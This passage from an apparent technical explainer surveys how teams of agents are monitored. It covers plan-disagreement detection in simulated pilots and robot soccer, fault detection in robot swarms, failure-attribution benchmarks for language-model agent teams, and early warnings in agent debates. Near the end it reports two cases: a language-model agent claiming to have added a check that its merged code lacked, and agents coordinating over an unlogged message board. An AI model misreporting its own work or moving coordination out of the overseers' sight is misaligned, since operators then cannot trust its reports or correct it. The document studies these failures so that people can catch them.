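Kaminka and Tambe tested both rules on a team of two attackers and a scout approaching a waypoint. Each pilot could notice the waypoint or miss it, which gives eight combinations. The pilots followed different plans in six of them.

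| Who watched, and what it assumed | Disagreements caught, out of 6 | False alarms, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, most agreement | 4 | 0 |
| Attacker, most disagreement | 6 | 2 |
| Scout, most agreement | 6 | 0 |

The scout did better because the attackers' behaviour was easier to read. The attackers land if they notice the waypoint and keep flying if they don't, whereas the scout flies on in both cases. Kaminka and Tambe use the term "key agent" for a team member whose behaviour differs visibly between two plans. They proved that a team can catch every disagreement without false alarms if each pair of plans has a key agent and every member watches the key agents. The proof assumes that the true plan is always among those a watcher considers.

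To find duplicates, the monitor instead raises an alarm when two agents seem to be doing the same thing. Assuming the most agreement between agents catches every duplicate but causes false alarms, which can be avoided by assuming the most disagreement, at the risk of missing some duplicates.

Kaminka and Tambe also measured how long disagreements lasted. Their "average time to agreement" runs from when one player adopts a new team plan until all the players follow the same plan again. In robot soccer, the 1997 team's defenders took an average of 57.5 time steps without messages and 6.8 with them. The 1998 defenders, who could see the game better, took 13.0 without messages and 4.0 with them. A program computed these figures afterwards from records of the players' actual plans, so the plans didn't have to be inferred.

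### Watching only some of the team

Comparing plans gets harder as a team grows. If each of *n* members could be following either of two plans, there are 2ⁿ combinations to consider. In *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents*, Kaminka and Bowling track only the combinations in which everyone agrees. If the observations rule all of those out, some members must disagree. Their program checked 3,000 simulated agents in less than half a second on average, compared with 400 to 650 seconds for the older method in the more realistic tests. However, it can't identify which agents disagree, so a slower program has to do that once it detects a disagreement.

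Kaminka and Bowling also proved that an ordinary member can watch just one key agent for each pair of plans that involves its current one, provided that the key agents all watch one another. Suppose a team of 1,000 has ten key agents for one pair of plans. The team needs 9,990 lines of sight or communication if everyone watches all ten, but only 1,080 if each ordinary member watches one.

Soccer players usually couldn't meet even this condition, because they could typically see only two or three key teammates. Across thousands of game situations, the players could have guaranteed detection by sight alone in only about 5%. Kaminka and Bowling suspected, but had not proved, that a weaker condition would be enough, which would raise the figure to over 70%. Agents can fill the gaps by sending messages that announce their plans, which leaves no doubt about what they are doing.

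A monitor could look for coordination failures among language-model agents by comparing the task each agent has claimed with the files it opens and changes. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) take a related approach in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, inferring software agents' plans from the messages the agents already send to one another.

### Finding the robot that behaves differently

A monitor that compares plans needs a list of the plans agents might follow. Tarapore and colleagues designed a method for swarms that instead learns what is normal while the robots work. Each robot records six yes-or-no facts about its neighbours, such as whether a neighbour is moving and whether it turns when others are close. A program modelled on the immune system treats common combinations of these facts as normal and rare ones as abnormal. The robots then vote on which of them is faulty.

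In simulations of 20 e-puck robots, one of which had a fault, the swarm identified some faults much more reliably than others. During four simple behaviours, such as flocking, it identified motor faults and two kinds of proximity sensor fault an average of 89% of the time. The average was 55% when the front proximity sensors detected nothing, and 32% when the sensor for locating neighbours gave random errors. When the robots searched for resources and carried them home, the swarm identified the fault in the neighbour-locating sensor only 1% of the time.

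Many of the missed faults did no harm at the time. The robots didn't use the sensor for locating neighbours during most of the resource task, so a robot with a faulty one behaved normally. In a flock, healthy robots moved out of the way of one that couldn't sense obstacles. A fault of this kind can stay hidden until the robot needs the broken part.

When all 20 robots were healthy, the swarm classified them correctly 97% to 99% of the time. The same error rate is a bigger problem in a larger swarm. Suppose the swarm flags a faulty robot 89% of the time and each healthy one 2% of the time. With one faulty robot in a swarm of 20, about 30% of flagged robots are healthy. With one in a swarm of 1,000, the swarm is flagging about 20 healthy robots at any moment, so automatically removing flagged robots could do more damage than the fault.

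Each robot collects nine seconds of classifications before it votes. A longer period would reduce false alarms but delay the response. Some apparent false alarms reflected real differences in behavior. In two flocking runs, the swarm flagged healthy robots that had wandered for 40 seconds to two minutes before finding the flock.

Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019) later moved the method from simulation to seven physical robots. In *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, they report that the robots reliably detected hardware faults in one another during three tasks, even when the swarm changed its behaviour partway through.

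### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Much of the research on language-model teams examines runs that have already failed. MAST sorts failures by type. The Who and When benchmark, from 2025, tests how well a program can read the record of a failed run and identify the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the step responsible for a failure as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. That step may come long before anything looks wrong. If an agent misreads a file at step 10 and this causes the program to crash at step 80, the responsible step is step 10.

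*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the agent that caused a failure is easier to identify than the step, because one agent may act many times. If four agents take 25 steps each, a random guess has a 25% chance of picking the right agent and a 1% chance of picking the right step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a newer benchmark, also gives credit for answers within a fixed number of steps of the right one.

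Results on Who and When are still modest. Nguyen and colleagues report three scores out of 100, each penalizing both wrong and missed answers. OpenAI's o3 scored 53 for identifying the agent, 15 for identifying the error and 7 for identifying both together. GPT-5.4, using their method for monitoring delegated work, scored 66, 24 and 15. Newer models may do better, but at this level an operator would have to check each answer before acting on it.

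The question also fits some coordination failures badly. *Error-Propagation Modeling* assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step, but Cursor's agents worked at the same time. If two agents claim a file simultaneously, changing either one's choice would prevent the clash, and neither choice came first. In the drones' log, B had good reason to claim place 3 because C's lease seemed to have run out. Blaming B would mislead the operator about the cause, which was a lost message and a rule that didn't require C to wait for an acknowledgement.

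### A warning one round ahead

A warning is more useful before the team settles on a bad answer. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to predict errors in debates between agents in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The agents first answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own for up to five rounds.

After each round of a debate, Pitre and colleagues' program predicts whether a particular error will begin in the next round. It uses 40 figures based on the agents' answers and stated confidence, such as the size of the majority, how many agents have just changed their minds and whether the group has just become unanimous. It doesn't read the agents' messages. The researchers tested it on 304 debates, half of which ended with the right answer, and compared it with GPT-4.1-mini, which read all the messages up to that point.

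| Error | Share caught by the program | Share of its warnings that were right | Share caught by GPT-4.1-mini | Share of its warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing too early | 69% | 60% | 46% | 46% |
| Failing to resolve a disagreement | 70% | 52% | 33% | 46% |
| Failing to recover after an agent had no answer | 74% | 88% | 63% | 72% |

For early agreement, this means the program caught about 92 of the 134 affected debates and gave false alarms in about 62 of the other 170. A rule that warned whenever agents disagreed caught 97% of affected debates, but only 45% of its warnings were right, because it warned about nearly every debate. For the last error in the table, warning whenever an agent gave no answer worked about as well as the program. It caught 92% of affected debates, and 74% of its warnings were right.

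The labels behind these figures are uncertain too. A language model decided where each error began. When it labelled the debates twice for early agreement, its labels matched for 81% of them. The agents also didn't share files or divide tasks, so the results provide little evidence about orphaned work or locks. Still, they suggest that changes in agents' choices can reveal problems that a language model misses when it reads the conversation.

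Not every error calls for action. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91% of 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but the groups in failed debates didn't recover. In 60% of failed debates, the group kept a wrong view of the question even after a correction, compared with 8% of successful debates.

Agents also have to respond well to an alarm. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, one existing system, GPTSwarm, reported 95% of the errors its tools returned and changed course after 95%, but only 33% of those changes solved or got around the problem. The figure was 67% for the researchers' own system, which makes the agent that delegated a task responsible for following up.

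### What a log can leave out

A log may show a task as complete when it isn't. In CooperBench, an agent reported adding a check that the merged code did not contain, and a log of its claims would have shown a finished task. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) proposes treating finished work as only a candidate until someone has verified and accepted it. A log can apply this rule by recording "reported complete" and "accepted" as separate entries and keeping the task open until a test passes or another agent confirms the result.

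Testing each part separately can still miss a mismatch between parts. In an example from Wang and Liu, a shop's software uses "cancelled" both for orders that customers call off and for orders that close automatically when the time to pay runs out. One agent adds a separate "expired" status for the automatic closures, while another updates the customer app using the old definition. Each agent's work may be correct under the definition it read, and each task is assigned to only one agent. Recording which version of the definition each agent used would expose the conflict.

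Agents may also coordinate through channels that the log doesn't cover, such as the unplanned message board that OpenAI's agents used. If two agents privately agree to swap tasks, each will appear to be neglecting its own. An operator therefore needs to check the log against file changes, network traffic or robot positions.

A mistake that the whole team shares is the hardest failure to detect. Kaminka and Tambe describe a scout that never finds the enemy while the attackers wait for its report. All three follow the same plan, so a monitor that looks for disagreement detects nothing, even though the mission has stalled. Tarapore and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. It treats common behaviour as normal, so it misses a fault that affects most of the swarm. Stated confidence doesn't help much either, because Pitre and colleagues found that agents grew more confident during debates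 even when their answers were wrong.

Catching a shared mistake requires evidence from outside the team, such as a test the agents didn't write, a person's inspection or a measure of real progress. A simple check is how long it has been since anyone last accepted a completed task. In the drones' log, no drone has reported finishing a place since 2:00. The same gap would appear if all four drones held valid leases and agreed with one another but were searching the wrong mountain.
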